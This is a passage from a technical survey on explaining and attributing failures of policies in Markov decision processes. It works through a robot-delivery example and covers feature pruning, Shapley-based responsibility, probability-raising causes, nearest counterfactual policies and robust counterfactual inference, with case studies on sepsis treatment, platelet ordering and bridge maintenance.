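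*Causal policy ranking* (McNamee and Chockler, 2021) replaces the counts with a direct estimate of a decision's effect. It compares the policy's expected reward with its expected reward when it picks one action at random and otherwise behaves as usual. We can do the same with the robot's crash probability, measured from the start of the trip. Picking at random in the depot gives (0.17 + 0.05) / 2 = 0.11, which is 0.06 below the original 0.17. Picking at random on the first visit to the corridor lowers the corridor's value from 0.2 to 0.125. The robot reaches the corridor with probability 0.8, so the effect is again 0.06. In preliminary tests on 20 small grids with lava, pruned policies based on this ranking performed about as well as those based on the spectrum method.

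The robot's scores under all these definitions are:

| Definition | Assumption about the other decisions | Depot | Corridor | Hall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visits by crashing runs | policy under test | 1 | 0.94 | 0.06 |
| Gap between actions, first round | safest behaviour | 0 | 0.075 | 0 |
| Gap between actions, "fast" fixed | safest behaviour where a choice remains | 0.12 | 0 | 0 |
| Spectrum-based (Ochiai) | random mixture of policy and defaults | 0.275 | 0.4 | 0.16 |
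| Causal effect | policy under test | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0 |

The depot ranks first, last or equal with the corridor, depending on the row. The causal effect is the most accurate measure here for a developer who wants to repair the policy with one change, because either change alone reduces the crash probability to 0.05. The first-round gap suits a designer who can still choose the whole policy and wants to know where they must choose carefully. Shapley values, which divide an outcome fairly among several contributors, average over many assumptions instead of committing to one.

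### Removing an input from the policy

A neural network policy receives each state as a list of inputs, such as a patient's age, blood pressure and last dose. To find which inputs the policy relies on, COOL-MC, a tool built around the Storm model checker, uses *feature pruning*. It sets all the connections from one input into the network to zero, rebuilds the induced Markov chain from the altered policy's decisions, and verifies the chain again. The change in the computed probability is the input's importance score.

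The score can be negative. Suppose the robot's policy is a network that takes the time left until the delivery is due as an input. If removing that input made the robot drive slowly and lowered its crash probability from 0.17 to 0.05, the developer would learn that the input makes the policy less safe.

The new probability comes from model checking, so it covers every run of the altered policy, unlike a score from simulated runs. The tool follows only the decisions that the policy makes, so it avoids building the full MDP. It requires a finite set of actions and a memoryless policy.

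#### Sepsis treatment

*Formally Verifying and Explaining Sepsis Treatment Policies with COOL-MC* (Gross, 2026) studies a benchmark built from about 17,000 intensive-care records. The benchmark groups patients' conditions into 716 states with 47 inputs each, and the policy chooses among 25 combinations of intravenous fluids and drugs that raise blood pressure. Model checking the full MDP showed that a patient survives with probability between 0.633 and 0.8751, depending on the policy. The network first learned to imitate an optimal policy that the model checker had computed, and after training it achieved the maximum of 0.8751.

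Removing the input for the amount of fluid given in the previous four hours reduced survival more than removing any other input. Gross checked this with *permutation importance*, which shuffles an input's values among the states and records how often the policy's action changes. The previous fluid dose was the most important input in 93.4% of states. From these results, which the survival probability alone does not reveal, he suspects that the policy continues or adjusts the last dose instead of responding to the patient's condition. Such a policy could fail for patients unlike those in the data.

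Both scores show that the network depends on the previous dose, but not how it uses that dose. The network receives only 716 different lists of inputs, one for each group of patients, and it may use the dose mainly to tell the groups apart. Comparing the chosen dose with the previous one in each state would help to show whether it does. Either way, the policy might do badly on new patients.

Gross notes that grouping patients loses clinical detail and that the records reflect treatment between 2001 and 2012. The benchmark's creators warn against using it to guide medical practice.

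#### Platelet orders

The platelet policy from *COOL-MC* decides how many units a blood bank should order each day. Platelets keep for only about five days, so the inputs include the stock at each remaining shelf life. Over 200 steps, the trained policy had a 0.029 probability of running out of platelets and a 0.0105 probability of filling the store, which risks waste. An optimal policy would run out with a probability of about 3 in 10 billion and never fill the store.

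| Removed input | Change in probability of running out | Change in probability of a full store |
|---|---|---|
| freshest stock | +1,048% | −3% |
| second-freshest stock | +883% | +22% |
| oldest stock | slight decrease | +37% |
| pending orders | none | none |

Without the input for the freshest stock, the probability of running out rises from 0.029 to about 0.33. The same input hardly matters for the other risk, so an input's score depends on which result is being explained as well as on the rest of the policy.

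Removing an input here means setting it to zero, which the network cannot distinguish from an empty shelf. The large increase is therefore odd, because a sensible policy should order more when the input shows no fresh platelets, and the blood bank should then run out less often. The network may have responded badly to combinations of inputs that were rare in training. If so, part of the score measures this response instead of the value of the missing information. Replacing the input with its average, or with several typical values, would help check this.

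The demand figures come from one regional blood bank in the Netherlands, and the model cuts off very high daily demand. Gross therefore doesn't expect the results to carry over directly to other hospitals.

#### Bridge maintenance

*COOL-MC* examines a policy that maintains three bridges over 20 years with a shared budget. Under this policy, at least one bridge fails with probability 0.0355, although the best policy could avoid failures entirely. The deterioration rates are largely artificial, so these figures are weak evidence about real bridges. The model also assumes that inspectors always rate a bridge's condition correctly, but in practice their ratings vary.

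In this study, Gross first measures how much a small change in each input affects the network's output, rather than removing inputs. The year has the highest average, at 2.53. Among the bridges, bridge 1 has the highest value (2.09), followed by bridge 2 (1.28) and bridge 3 (0.88). He interprets this as a bias towards bridge 1. Since the model's bridges are not identical, unequal sensitivity to them is not necessarily a fault.

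He then reduces the ten-point rating of bridge 1 to three levels and verifies the policy again. The failure probability changes only from 0.03547 to 0.03542. The network's output depends on small differences in the rating, but these differences hardly affect whether a bridge fails. The test doesn't show that the policy could do without the rating, because the three levels still distinguish good, middling and bad condition.

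Feeding the network a false value can also test a specific suspicion. The policy isn't penalized for failures after year 20, so it might neglect the bridges towards the end. Gross altered the year input so that it always indicated one of the last four years. The failure probability rose from 0.0355 to 0.0754, which fits the suspicion and gives the developer a specific problem to fix in training, for example by adding a penalty based on the bridges' final condition.

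## Assigning responsibility and identifying causes

Entering the corridor and driving fast there together push the robot's crash probability over the limit. Reversing either decision lowers the probability from 0.17 to 0.05. If we credit each decision with the whole difference of 0.12, the credits add up to 0.24, twice the actual difference. A definition of *responsibility* therefore needs a rule for dividing the 0.12, while a definition of *cause* needs a test for which states count as causes.

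### Dividing the excess between two decisions

The *Shapley value*, which Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953, is a rule for dividing a joint result among several participants. If they join one after another, each gets credit for the change in the result when they join. Since no order is special, the rule averages each participant's credit over all orders.

In the robot example, the participants are the two states where the robot has a choice of action. A state joins when we replace its action with a safe one. Until then, the robot follows the policy under test in that state.

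| Order of the changes | Reduction credited to the depot | Reduction credited to the corridor |
|---|---|---|
| depot, then corridor | 0.12 | 0 |
| corridor, then depot | 0 | 0.12 |
| average | 0.06 | 0.06 |

The second change never adds anything, because 0.05 is already the minimal probability. With n participants there are n! orders, and many of them put the same group C ahead of a given participant i. Collecting these orders gives the usual formula:

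share(i) = Σ |C|! · (n − |C| − 1)! / n! · (v(C ∪ {i}) − v(C))

The sum runs over all groups C that do not contain i, and v(C) is the reduction that group C achieves. With two participants, every weight is 1/2, so the depot gets ½ · (0.12 − 0) + ½ · (0.12 − 0.12) = 0.06.

The shares always add up to the total, and the hall's share is zero because it offers no choice. But a decision's share can be smaller than the effect of repairing it. Here each share is 0.06, while repairing either decision alone would remove the whole excess of 0.12. If a third decision could also have prevented the excess by itself, each share would fall to 0.04, but any single repair would still remove 0.12.

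This calculation is only an illustration. Much of the published work concerns *transition systems*, which have states and choices but no probabilities. The definitions for these systems are simpler and already show how credit is divided. Definitions for probabilistic models include one for games with several agents and one for Markov chains with adjustable parameters.

### What a state could influence in general

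*Forward* responsibility concerns what a state could influence before anything has gone wrong. *Responsibility and verification* (Mascle, Baier and colleagues, 2021) defines it for transition systems using a game in which one player controls a group of states and tries to meet the requirement, while an opponent controls the rest. A group has the value 1 if controlling it is enough to guarantee the requirement, and 0 otherwise. The Shapley value then turns these group values into a share for each state. If the player starts with every state and gives them up one at a time in a random order, a state's share is the probability that the guarantee is lost when the player gives up that state.

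One example is a program that repeatedly tests a server. After a wrong answer it tests again, and after a right answer it may wait before the next test. The tests must go on forever, and wrong answers must eventually stop. The server can violate this requirement by failing again and again, and the waiting state can violate it by never returning to the test. Each has a 1/2 share of the responsibility. With a backup server, the testing state can choose which server to test. Meeting the requirement then depends on the waiting state and any two of the other three states, which are the testing state and the two servers. If one server fails, the testing state can avoid it. The waiting state's share remains 1/2, and the other three get 1/6 each.

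An older measure of a state's responsibility, by Chockler, Halpern and Kupferman, is 1 divided by the size of the smallest group in which the state makes the difference. When Mascle and colleagues adapt it to this example, all four states get 1/3, because the smallest sufficient group has three members. The measure doesn't reflect that the system can survive the loss of either server but not of the waiting state.

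The yes-or-no definition would give every state in the robot example a share of 0, because even the most careful policy crashes with probability 0.05, so no group of states can guarantee safety. We could instead ask which groups can keep the crash probability at or below 0.1. The depot can do this alone by choosing "hall", and so can the corridor by choosing "slow", so each would get a share of 1/2.

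### What a state could have changed in one failure

*Backward* responsibility concerns what a state could have changed in a run that failed, which is what an investigator wants to know after an accident. *Backward Responsibility in Transition Systems Using General Power Indices* (Baier, van den Bossche and colleagues, 2024) defines it for transition systems with states that a run must never reach. In the paper's introductory example, a small railway has a first switch that sends each train to switch A or switch B, and each of these can send it on to the destination or onto an unfinished track. In the failed run, a train goes through the first switch and switch A onto the unfinished track.

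The definition keeps the observed choice in every state of the run except those in the group under examination. A different choice at switch A could have averted the accident by itself. The first switch could have sent the train to B, but the run doesn't include a choice at B. The *optimistic* version assumes that choices in states off the run would have helped satisfy the requirement, and the *pessimistic* version assumes that they would have worked against it.

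| Switch | Forward | Backward, pessimistic | Backward, optimistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| first switch | 1/3 | 1/6 | 1/2 |
| A, on the train's path | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1/2 |
| B, off the train's path | 1/3 | 1/6 | 0 |

In the pessimistic version, B has a positive share of the responsibility although the train never came near it. The first switch can prevent the accident only together with B, so the two split the responsibility for that way of preventing it.

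Baier and colleagues prove that optimistic responsibility gives an equal share to every state that could have averted the failure alone, and nothing to any other state. These shares are enough to find where a lost game became unwinnable. In a game of Peg Solitaire that ended with several pegs left on the board, the last position with a positive share was the last one from which the player could still have won.

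The pessimistic version can rank states. In a model of the tracks at Dresden Central Station, a train arrived at the wrong platform. One switch could have corrected the route on its own and got a 3/4 share of the responsibility. Three others could have corrected it only together and got 1/12 each. Four more switches lay on an alternative route, but they got 0 because that route also depended on the switch with the 3/4 share.

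The ranking is hard to compute. Baier, Klatt and colleagues (2025) summarise the complexity for requirements to avoid or reach certain states in *Backward Responsibility in Transition Systems Beyond Safety*. The class #P contains counting problems and is generally considered harder than NP.

| Version | Does a state have any share? | How large is the share? |
|---|---|---|
| forward | NP-complete | #P-complete |
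| backward, pessimistic | NP-complete | #P-complete |
| backward, optimistic | polynomial time | polynomial time |

For requirements to visit certain states again and again, a polynomial-time algorithm can decide whether a state has any optimistic share of responsibility. The shares can differ in size, because a run may need the right choices in several states before it can return to its goal.

The 2024 tool handles larger models by sampling groups at random. After 60 seconds of sampling, its estimates had a standard deviation of 0.0011 for a file-transfer model with 886 states and 0.0104 for a 1,280-state model of generals who must decide independently whether to attack. The larger models had no exact values to compare with, so their deviation measures only how far the runs differ from their own average. With 5,192 states, 60 seconds left too many groups unexamined. Sorting those states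 into 64 blocks, one for each piece of the file, reduced the deviation to 0.0006 after one second.

Using blocks saves time, but it also changes the shares. Suppose five switches replace switch B, and the first switch can send the train to any of them. The first switch has a pessimistic share of 0.357 if we treat all the switches separately, but only 1/6 if we treat the five as one block, perhaps because a single controller operates them. *Responsibility in Actor-Based Systems* (Baier, Klüppelholz and Lehmann, 2024) lets engineers choose blocks that match the modules, variable values or actions of a program. This makes the shares easier to relate to something a person can repair, but two engineers who divide the program differently will get different shares.

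The 2025 paper uses blocks only as an intermediate step. Its algorithm can start with all states in one block, then repeatedly check which blocks can affect the outcome and split one of them. It stops when each block that can affect the outcome contains a single state. These are exactly the states with a positive share of responsibility. In a worked example with eleven states, four splits isolate the four responsible ones. Baier and colleagues report that this can be several orders of magnitude faster on large models with few responsible states, and they use it with blocks to locate an error in a model of a medical laboratory.

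All of these results rely on a different choice having a definite outcome, which is true in a transition system but not in an MDP such as the robot's model. Suppose the robot crashed at its first "fast" attempt. If it had driven slowly, it would have crashed with probability 0.05. The model shows how much safer driving slowly was, but not whether the robot would have crashed in this particular run.

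### Parameters and agents in probabilistic models

A *parametric Markov chain* has variables in place of some of its probabilities. Let x be the probability that the robot chooses "corridor" in the depot, and y the probability that it chooses "fast" on each visit to the corridor. Solving the equations from the first section gives the crash probability:

0.05 + 0.06 · x · y / (1 − 0.5 · y)

*Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems* (Mu and Najib, 2026) describes earlier work that uses such chains to attribute a change in a probability to the parameters that changed. For the robot, this would explain why the new version of a policy is worse than the old one, and the attribution would depend on both versions. If the old version chose "corridor" and "slow", only y has changed, and it accounts for the whole rise of 0.12. If the old version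 chose "hall" and "slow", both parameters have changed and neither has any effect without the other, so the Shapley value gives each 0.06.

Mu and Najib assign responsibility to agents. In their example, two autonomous vehicles approach a snowy junction and neither brakes, so they collide. Had they braked, the first would have failed to stop with probability 0.2 and the second with probability 0.6. The value of a group of agents is the probability of a crash when its members behave as they did and all other agents do their best to prevent it.

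| Vehicles that still do not brake | Crash probability |
|---|---|
| neither | 0.2 · 0.6 = 0.12 |
| only the first | 0.6 |
| only the second | 0.2 |
| both | 1 |

The Shapley formula gives the first vehicle ½ · (0.6 − 0.12) + ½ · (1 − 0.2) = 0.64 and the second ½ · (0.2 − 0.12) + ½ · (1 − 0.6) = 0.24. The total is 0.88, because nobody could have avoided the remaining 0.12. The first vehicle has the larger share because its brakes were more likely to work.

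If we treat the depot and the corridor as two agents, this definition also gives each a share of 0.06, although it works in the opposite direction from the calculation at the start of this section. The definition formally covers only outcomes within a fixed number of moves, and with a bound of ten moves, each share is 0.0598.

Mu and Najib show that the shares add up to the avoidable part of the probability, that agents with equal influence get equal shares, and that an agent without influence gets none. They also state that an agent's share cannot fall when we widen the outcome, provided that the wider outcome is avoidable, but the robot is a counterexample. We can widen the outcome "crashes in the corridor" to "enters the corridor", which the robot can avoid by choosing "hall". The corridor's share of the first outcome is 0.06, since driving slowly would lower that outcome's probability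 from 0.16 to 0.04. Its share of the second is 0, because nothing the robot does in the corridor affects whether it gets there. The published proof assumes that larger values for every group mean larger shares, but the shares depend on the differences between those values. The counterexample does not invalidate the definition, and a share of 0 seems right here, but an assessor should not treat the share for a broad outcome as an upper limit on the shares for the narrower outcomes within it.

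Computing an agent's share of responsibility takes polynomial space. The algorithm goes through every group of agents, so each additional agent doubles the work. Mu and Najib also calculate how agents would behave if they weighed their own share against their reward.

### Ranking the parts of a counterexample

The simplest counterfactual view is that one event causes another if the second would not have happened without the first. This view fails when a backup would have produced the same result. Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl's definition handles backups by counting an event as a cause if the result depends on it after some set of other changes. The event's *degree of responsibility* is 1/(k + 1), where k is the smallest number of other changes needed.

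*Debugging of Markov Decision Processes (MDPs) Models* (Debbi, 2016) applies this definition to path counterexamples. The method starts from the fewest paths that together break the limit, choosing the set with the highest total probability if several are equally small. It then switches each fact that the model records about a state on these paths, such as "loaded", from true to false or the reverse. If the remaining valid paths no longer break the limit, the fact has responsibility 1. If k other facts about the same state have to be switched as well, it has responsibility 1/(k + 1). To rank the facts, the method multiplies each responsibility by the total probability of the paths in the set that visit the state.

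Suppose the robot's requirement counts a crash only if the robot was always loaded or moving beforehand. The robot is loaded but standing still in the depot, and loaded and moving in the corridor. For a limit of 0.1, the list contains the two most probable crash paths, which have a total probability of 0.12 and both visit the depot and the corridor. Switching "loaded" in the depot invalidates both paths, so this fact has responsibility 1 and scores 1 · 0.12 = 0.12. Switching only "loaded" in the corridor invalidates neither path, because "moving" still holds there. "Loaded" and "moving" in the corridor therefore have responsibility 1/2 each, and each scores 1/2 · 0.12 = 0.06.

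The scores identify conditions that the violation depends on, but not decisions that the policy should change. For example, a developer can't repair the robot by declaring that it is not loaded in the depot. Debbi therefore adds a degree of *blame* for actions, which takes into account how much of the list's probability passes through each transition. In the robot's list, this is 0.12 for both the transition from the depot to the corridor and the crash under "fast", and 0.04 for the transition that leaves the robot in the corridor. A developer can trace these figures to commands in the model's source code. But because the list follows a single policy, "slow" never appears in it, and the ranking cannot show that a better action was available.

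The result also leaves out any state that the path list misses. With a limit of 0.1, the hall gets no score. With a limit of 0.15, the list needs its one path through the hall to break the limit, so facts about the hall can reach responsibility 1. Every path in a shortest list is needed in this way, because an unneeded path would have been left out. A state's rank therefore depends mostly on the probability of the paths through it.

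### States that make a crash more likely

A *probability-raising cause* requires no hypothetical changes to the model. Baier, Funke and colleagues (2022), in *On probability-raising causality in Markov decision processes*, define it as a set of states that the system visits before the target and whose visit makes the target more likely than it was at the start:

Pr(target | visit to the cause) > Pr(target)

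In the Markov chain of the policy under test, the corridor is such a cause because the crash probability there is 0.2, higher than the overall probability of 0.17. The hall is not a cause, since the crash probability there is 0.05. The depot cannot be a cause under any policy, because every run starts there and so the two sides of the inequality are equal.

A set with several states can meet the condition in two ways. In a *strict* cause, each state must raise the probability, while in a *global* cause only the set as a whole must do so. In an example by Baier and colleagues, the target has probability 1/2. A run visits state c₁ with probability 1/3 and then always reaches the target, or visits c₂ with probability 1/3 and then reaches it with probability 1/4. Runs that visit either state reach the target with probability 5/8, so the two states form a global cause, but not a strict one because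 c₂ lowers the probability. Strict causes suit a developer who wants to know which states to avoid. Global causes suit a monitor that cannot distinguish certain states, or a question about all the states that one agent controls. For the robot, the corridor and the hall together are not a global cause, because every run visits one of them and the probability stays at 0.17.

In an MDP, the inequality must hold under every policy that can reach the cause. The corridor fails this test because, if the robot chooses "corridor" and then "slow", the crash probability is 0.05 both in the corridor and at the start. The robot's MDP therefore has no probability-raising cause. If "fast" were the only action in the corridor, the corridor would pass, since its crash probability would always be 0.2 and no policy could raise the depot's above 0.17. Once the robot reaches a cause in this strong sense, no policy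 can remove the danger. A developer looking for a bad decision should apply the test to the induced Markov chain instead.

Checking only the simple policies is not enough to establish that a state is a cause. In another example from the paper, one action leads straight to the target, and the other leads with probability 1/2 to a state c, from which the target is reached with probability 1/2. Under a policy that always takes the second action, visiting c raises the probability of reaching the target from 1/4 to 1/2, so the condition holds. A policy that always takes the first action never visits c, so the condition does not apply to it. But a policy that chooses between the actions with a fair coin reaches the target with probability 5/8. Visiting c lowers that probability to 1/2, so c is not a cause. Other examples require a policy that remembers its earlier actions.

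Causes can differ greatly in how much of the outcome they account for, so Baier and colleagues borrow measures from statistics. For the corridor under the tested policy, they come out as follows:

| Measure | Meaning | Corridor |
|---|---|---|
| recall | proportion of crashes that follow a visit to the cause | 0.16 / 0.17 = 0.94 |
| coverage ratio | crashes after a visit, divided by crashes without one | 0.16 / 0.01 = 16 |
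| precision | probability of a crash after a visit | 0.2 |
| f-score | harmonic mean of recall and precision | 0.33 |

The recall equals the corridor's importance score based on visits by crashing runs in the previous section. An alarm that sounds whenever the robot enters the corridor would precede 94% of crashes, but four out of five alarms would be false. The f-score is low because of these false alarms, which don't affect recall or the coverage ratio.

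*Foundations of Probability-Raising Causality in Markov Decision Processes* (Baier, Piribauer and Ziemek, 2022) shows that all these measures can be computed in polynomial time for a given cause. Polynomial time is also enough to check whether a set is a strict cause and to find the strict cause with the best recall, which also has the best coverage ratio. Finding the strict cause with the best f-score takes polynomial time in Markov chains, but the known method for MDPs guarantees only polynomial space. Global causes are harder. Checking whether a set is a global cause takes polynomial time in Markov chains and is in coNP for MDPs, which means that if the set is not a global cause, there is always a short proof that it isn't. Deciding whether any global cause reaches a given recall is NP-complete even for Markov chains.

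Raising the probability of an effect is weaker than causing it in the everyday sense. Suppose a wet floor makes the robot likely to crash and also switches on a warning lamp. The state with the lamp on counts as a cause because crashes are more likely from there, but disconnecting the lamp wouldn't prevent any crashes. To find out whether an action makes a difference, we have to compare policies that take it with policies that don't. Baier and colleagues mention a logic by Dimitrova and colleagues that can express this comparison. For the robot in the corridor, it compares the 0.2 for "fast" with the 0.05 for "slow".

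### Whether "responsible" means more than "able to change the result"

In the optimistic backward version, a state has a share of responsibility exactly when it could have averted the failure alone. The pessimistic and probabilistic versions add assumptions about what the other states or agents would have done, and a rule for dividing responsibility. None of these versions takes into account what an agent knew, intended or had a duty to do. According to the 2024 paper on backward responsibility, its notion involves no moral considerations. Mu and Najib say that they are not trying to formalise moral responsibility, although they hope their approach can contribute to doing so.

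The two-vehicle example shows how much this measure of responsibility can differ from the everyday meaning. The second vehicle has the smaller share, 0.24, because its brakes would probably have failed anyway. With perfect brakes, its share would be 0.6 and the first vehicle's would fall to 0.4. An owner who neglects the brakes therefore lowers the vehicle's share of the responsibility for a crash. An accident investigator would ask why the brakes were so poor, but their condition is a fixed assumption in the model.

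The model also limits who or what can be held responsible. The hall gets a share of 0 under every Shapley-based definition because it has only one action. If the model builder had included another action, such as "stop and call for help", the hall might have a positive share. The calculation leaves out the people who trained the policy, wrote the model or approved the robot for use. If the corridor bears half of the responsibility, an overseer can take this to mean that, among the choices included in the model, the choice made there was one of two equally effective places to prevent the excess.

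## Finding the smallest policy change that reverses the verdict

When a policy fails, a *counterfactual policy* is one that meets the limit while staying as close as possible to the original. The few decisions that differ explain the failure, because changing them would have made the original policy pass. A developer can also ask the model checker for the safest policy, but in a large model this may differ from the failed one in thousands of states, and most of those differences may have nothing to do with the failure.

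Changing either of the robot's two decisions is enough to meet the limit of 0.1, so counting changed decisions gives a tie.

### What counts as close

Allowing partial changes breaks the tie. Suppose the robot chooses "corridor" at the depot with probability x, and "fast" on each visit to the corridor with probability y. Its crash probability, from the previous section, is 0.05 + 0.06 · x · y / (1 − 0.5 · y). If the robot always drives fast (y = 1), x must be at most 5/12 to meet the limit of 0.1. If it always chooses "corridor" (x = 1), y must be at most 10/17. The probability of the original choice therefore has to fall by at least 7/12 at the depot, but only by 7/17 at the corridor.

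Kobialka, Gerlach and colleagues, in *Counterfactual Strategies for Markov Decision Processes* (2025), measure a policy's change in each state by how much probability moves between actions. From these changes they define three distances between policies: the number of states with any change, the largest change in a single state, and the average change over all states.

| Changed policy for the robot | Crash probability | States changed | Largest change | Average change |
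|---|---|---|---|---|
| "fast" with probability 10/17 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.41 | 0.08 |
| "corridor" with probability 5/12 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.58 | 0.12 |
| "corridor" and "fast" with probability 0.728 each | 0.1 | 2 | 0.27 | 0.11 |
| always "slow" | 0.05 | 1 | 1 | 0.2 |

If we want to alter only one state or keep the average change low, it is better to change the policy in the corridor, where a smaller change is enough. If we only want to keep the largest change small, it is better to adjust both states a little. Kobialka and colleagues add the three measures together in their experiments. For the robot, this favors the change in the corridor.

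The paper's running example is a client who applies for a loan and gives up easily. The bank accepts half of all correctly completed applications at once and sends the rest back for rework, and this client then quits with probability 0.7. The client's overall probability of ending up without a loan is 0.411. To reduce this to 0.2, the counterfactual policy changes only the decision after rework, raising the probability of resubmitting from 0.3 to 0.86. Spreading the change over several states would reduce the largest change only slightly, from 0.56 to 0.51.

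### Searching for the nearest policy

The search is an optimisation problem. Its unknowns are the new policy's action probabilities, the probability of reaching the target from each state, and a switch for each state that is 1 if the decision there changes. The solver minimises the distance, subject to the reachability equations and the limit. For the robot's corridor, the equation is:

x(corridor) = y · (0.1 + 0.5 · x(corridor)) + (1 − y) · 0.05

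The equation multiplies two unknowns, y and x(corridor), so the problem is not linear, unlike the search for a smallest subsystem. It isn't convex either, so a mixture of two solutions need not be a solution. For example, the first two policies in the table both have a crash probability of exactly 0.1, but averaging their action probabilities gives a policy that crashes with probability 0.106.

How hard it is to find the nearest policy is still an open question, which Kobialka and colleagues list as future work. They conclude from the lack of convexity that no polynomial-time algorithm exists, but a nonconvex formulation doesn't rule one out. The search for the minimal probability contains the same products when written this way, and it can be solved efficiently.

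Tests of the method used models learned from records of real processes, with ten random starting policies per model and limits from 0.0001 to 1. For two loan datasets and a service that tests programming skills, every search finished within about five seconds. In one loan example, the changed policy reduced the probability of a negative outcome from 0.64 to 0.09.

The models of music-streaming sessions were much larger. Kobialka and colleagues conclude that the method is efficient for models with up to 10,000 states and 20,000 transitions, but most of the problems it solved on these models needed no real search. Of the 1,100 problems that used a tenth of the streaming data, 700 had a limit of 0.4 or higher and were trivial, and 388 had a limit that no policy could meet. In the other 12, ten searches found a changed policy and proved it to be the nearest, and two ran out of time. With half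 of the data or more, every search with a limit of 0.2 or 0.3 ran out of time.

A developer may not like the nearest policy, so the method can produce several different ones. After finding each policy, it searches again with an added reward for diversity, which is the determinant of a matrix whose entries are 1/(1 + distance between two policies). The determinant is 0 if two policies are identical and grows as the distance between them increases. For the robot, the second policy chooses "corridor" with probability 5/12. In the experiments with the loan and skills-test data, the second and third policies were only slightly further from the original policy than the first, and each changed some actions that the earlier ones had not.

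### What would have happened in one run

An investigator might ask a similar-sounding question: if the robot crashed at its first "fast" attempt, would it also have crashed driving slowly?

The MDP's probability of 0.05 for "slow" isn't enough to determine whether driving slowly would have prevented this crash, because the crash is evidence about the conditions during the run. If the floor was wet, driving slowly might not have helped either. A *structural causal model* calculates the next state from the current state, the action and a hidden random input that stands for everything the model leaves out. The investigator works out which inputs are compatible with the crash, then applies the other action with those same inputs.

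Many causal models fit the same MDP. In each of the following, "fast" crashes for 10% of inputs and "slow" for 5%:

| Relation between the two actions | Probability that "slow" would also have crashed |
|---|---|
| every input that makes "slow" crash also makes "fast" crash | 0.05 / 0.1 = 0.5 |
| the two crashes are independent | 0.05 |
| no input makes both crash | 0 |

No number of test drives can decide between them, because each attempt shows the result of only one action.

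*Counterfactual Explanations in Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty* (Tsirtsis, De and Gomez Rodriguez, 2021) settles the matter by assuming a particular causal model, the *Gumbel-max* model. It draws a random bonus for each possible next state, adds it to the logarithm of that state's probability, and moves to the state with the highest total. The crash suggests that the bonus for crashing was high, and the same bonus applies to "slow". Under this model, the robot would have crashed anyway with probability 0.4. The model also has a property called *counterfactual stability*, which means that the outcome changes only if the new action makes some other outcome more likely relative to the one that occurred. Here, "slow" makes delivery more likely relative to crashing.

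Tsirtsis and colleagues then look for the best alternative sequence of actions that differs from the observed run in at most k actions. Their algorithm works backwards from the end of the run. For each state and number of remaining changes, it compares keeping the observed action with switching to the best other action, which uses one change. It runs in polynomial time.

They applied this to 73 patients who had received up to 20 weekly sessions of therapy for depression. The states were five levels of severity, and the actions were eleven themes that the therapist could choose for a session. The best alternative would have improved the outcome only modestly for most patients, but by more than 3% for 20% of them. For one patient, changing three sessions gave an average improvement of 9.5%. The alternatives consistently replaced some sessions on restructuring thoughts with sessions on becoming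 more active, especially when the patient was getting worse. A clinical psychologist involved in the original trial found this sensible. Her opinion supports the change as general practice, but it can't confirm that this patient would have recovered better.

The assumed model can give strange answers. If the investigator asks about choosing "hall" in the depot instead, the Gumbel-max model again gives a crash probability of 0.4. It uses the same bonuses at a given moment wherever the robot is, so bad luck in the corridor carries over to the hall. If the model builder had used separate crash states for the corridor and the hall, the answer would be only 0.07, even though the robot's risks would be the same.

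*Counterfactual Influence in Markov Decision Processes* (Kazemi, Lally and colleagues, 2024) describes two further problems. An alternative run may soon visit different states, where repeating the observed actions makes little sense. It may also reach a state that shares no possible next states with the observed run's state at the same step. The Gumbel-max model then gives the ordinary MDP probabilities, so the result is no longer specific to the patient or robot that was observed. Kazemi and colleagues remove actions that lead to such states, or require the observed run to have some influence at least once every few steps. A stricter requirement leaves less room for the alternative to improve on what happened.

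### Bounds in place of an assumed causal model

*Robust Counterfactual Inference in Markov Decision Processes* (Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti, 2025) calculates the lowest and highest answers that any compatible causal model can give, instead of choosing one model. In principle, this means considering every table that assigns a next state to each action in each state, and every way of distributing probability among these tables. The robot has five actions and five states, which makes 5⁵ = 3,125 tables, and the number grows exponentially with the size of the model. Lally and colleagues prove that simple formulas give the same bounds.

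For the crash under "fast", the upper bound for "slow" is 0.05/0.1 = 0.5. The lower bound would be 0, but an added assumption called *counterfactual monotonicity* raises it to 0.05. This assumption includes the condition that observing an outcome can't make it less likely under another action. The investigator can therefore conclude only that driving slowly would still have led to a crash with a probability between 0.05 and 0.5. The same bounds hold for the hall, whether or not it has its own crash state.

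Lally and colleagues use the bounds to find a policy with the best guaranteed result across all compatible models. They compared it with the policy from the Gumbel-max model in five settings, including grids, sepsis treatment and aircraft navigation. The robust policy had the better worst case in all five, as expected, because the method optimises the worst case. For one sepsis run that ended badly, the Gumbel-max policy did better on average, though neither policy reliably improved on what had happened. The bounds are most informative when there is little randomness. The average gap between them was 0.08 on a grid where moves usually succeed, compared with 0.55 on a more random version.

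These bounds assume that the MDP's probabilities are exact. *Robust Counterfactuals for Markov Decision Processes under Statistical and Causal Uncertainties* (Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti, 2026) allows each probability to lie anywhere in an interval estimated from data. With the earlier interval of about 0.07 to 0.13 for a crash under "fast", the upper bound for "slow" rises from 0.5 to 0.05/0.07 ≈ 0.71, even if we know the 0.05 exactly.

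The 2026 method also finds the smallest number of action changes that guarantees a required average result under every compatible model. In one run on a grid, the agent walked into a fire. Changing one action avoided the fire in most alternative runs, but none of them reached the goal. With two changes, more than 60% of the alternative runs reached it. The Gumbel-max model often underestimated how many changes were needed, so an investigator relying on it could blame one decision when changing it alone might not have been enough.

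For the crashed robot, no change of action guarantees a crash probability of 0.1 or less, because the upper bound is 0.5 for both "slow" and "hall". The developer's question concerns all future runs, and its answer does not depend on the causal model. If the MDP is correct, always driving slowly lowers the crash probability to 0.05.

### When a suggested change is useless

A suggestion to drive slowly doesn't help if the delivery schedule rules it out, nor does a suggestion to use the hall if it is closed at night. Kobialka and colleagues call a suggestion *actionable* if it changes only actions that the user controls. Their method ensures this only if the model builder has correctly separated the user's actions from everyone else's. An action can also look available but be missing from the data. At each level of severity, Tsirtsis and colleagues exclude any theme that no therapist in the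 data had used, because its effect there is unknown.

Some suggested changes meet the limit but keep the system from doing its job. For example, replacing "fast" with "wait" changes only one decision and prevents nearly all crashes, but it also prevents most deliveries. A developer can rule out such changes by adding a minimum delivery probability to the requirements before searching.

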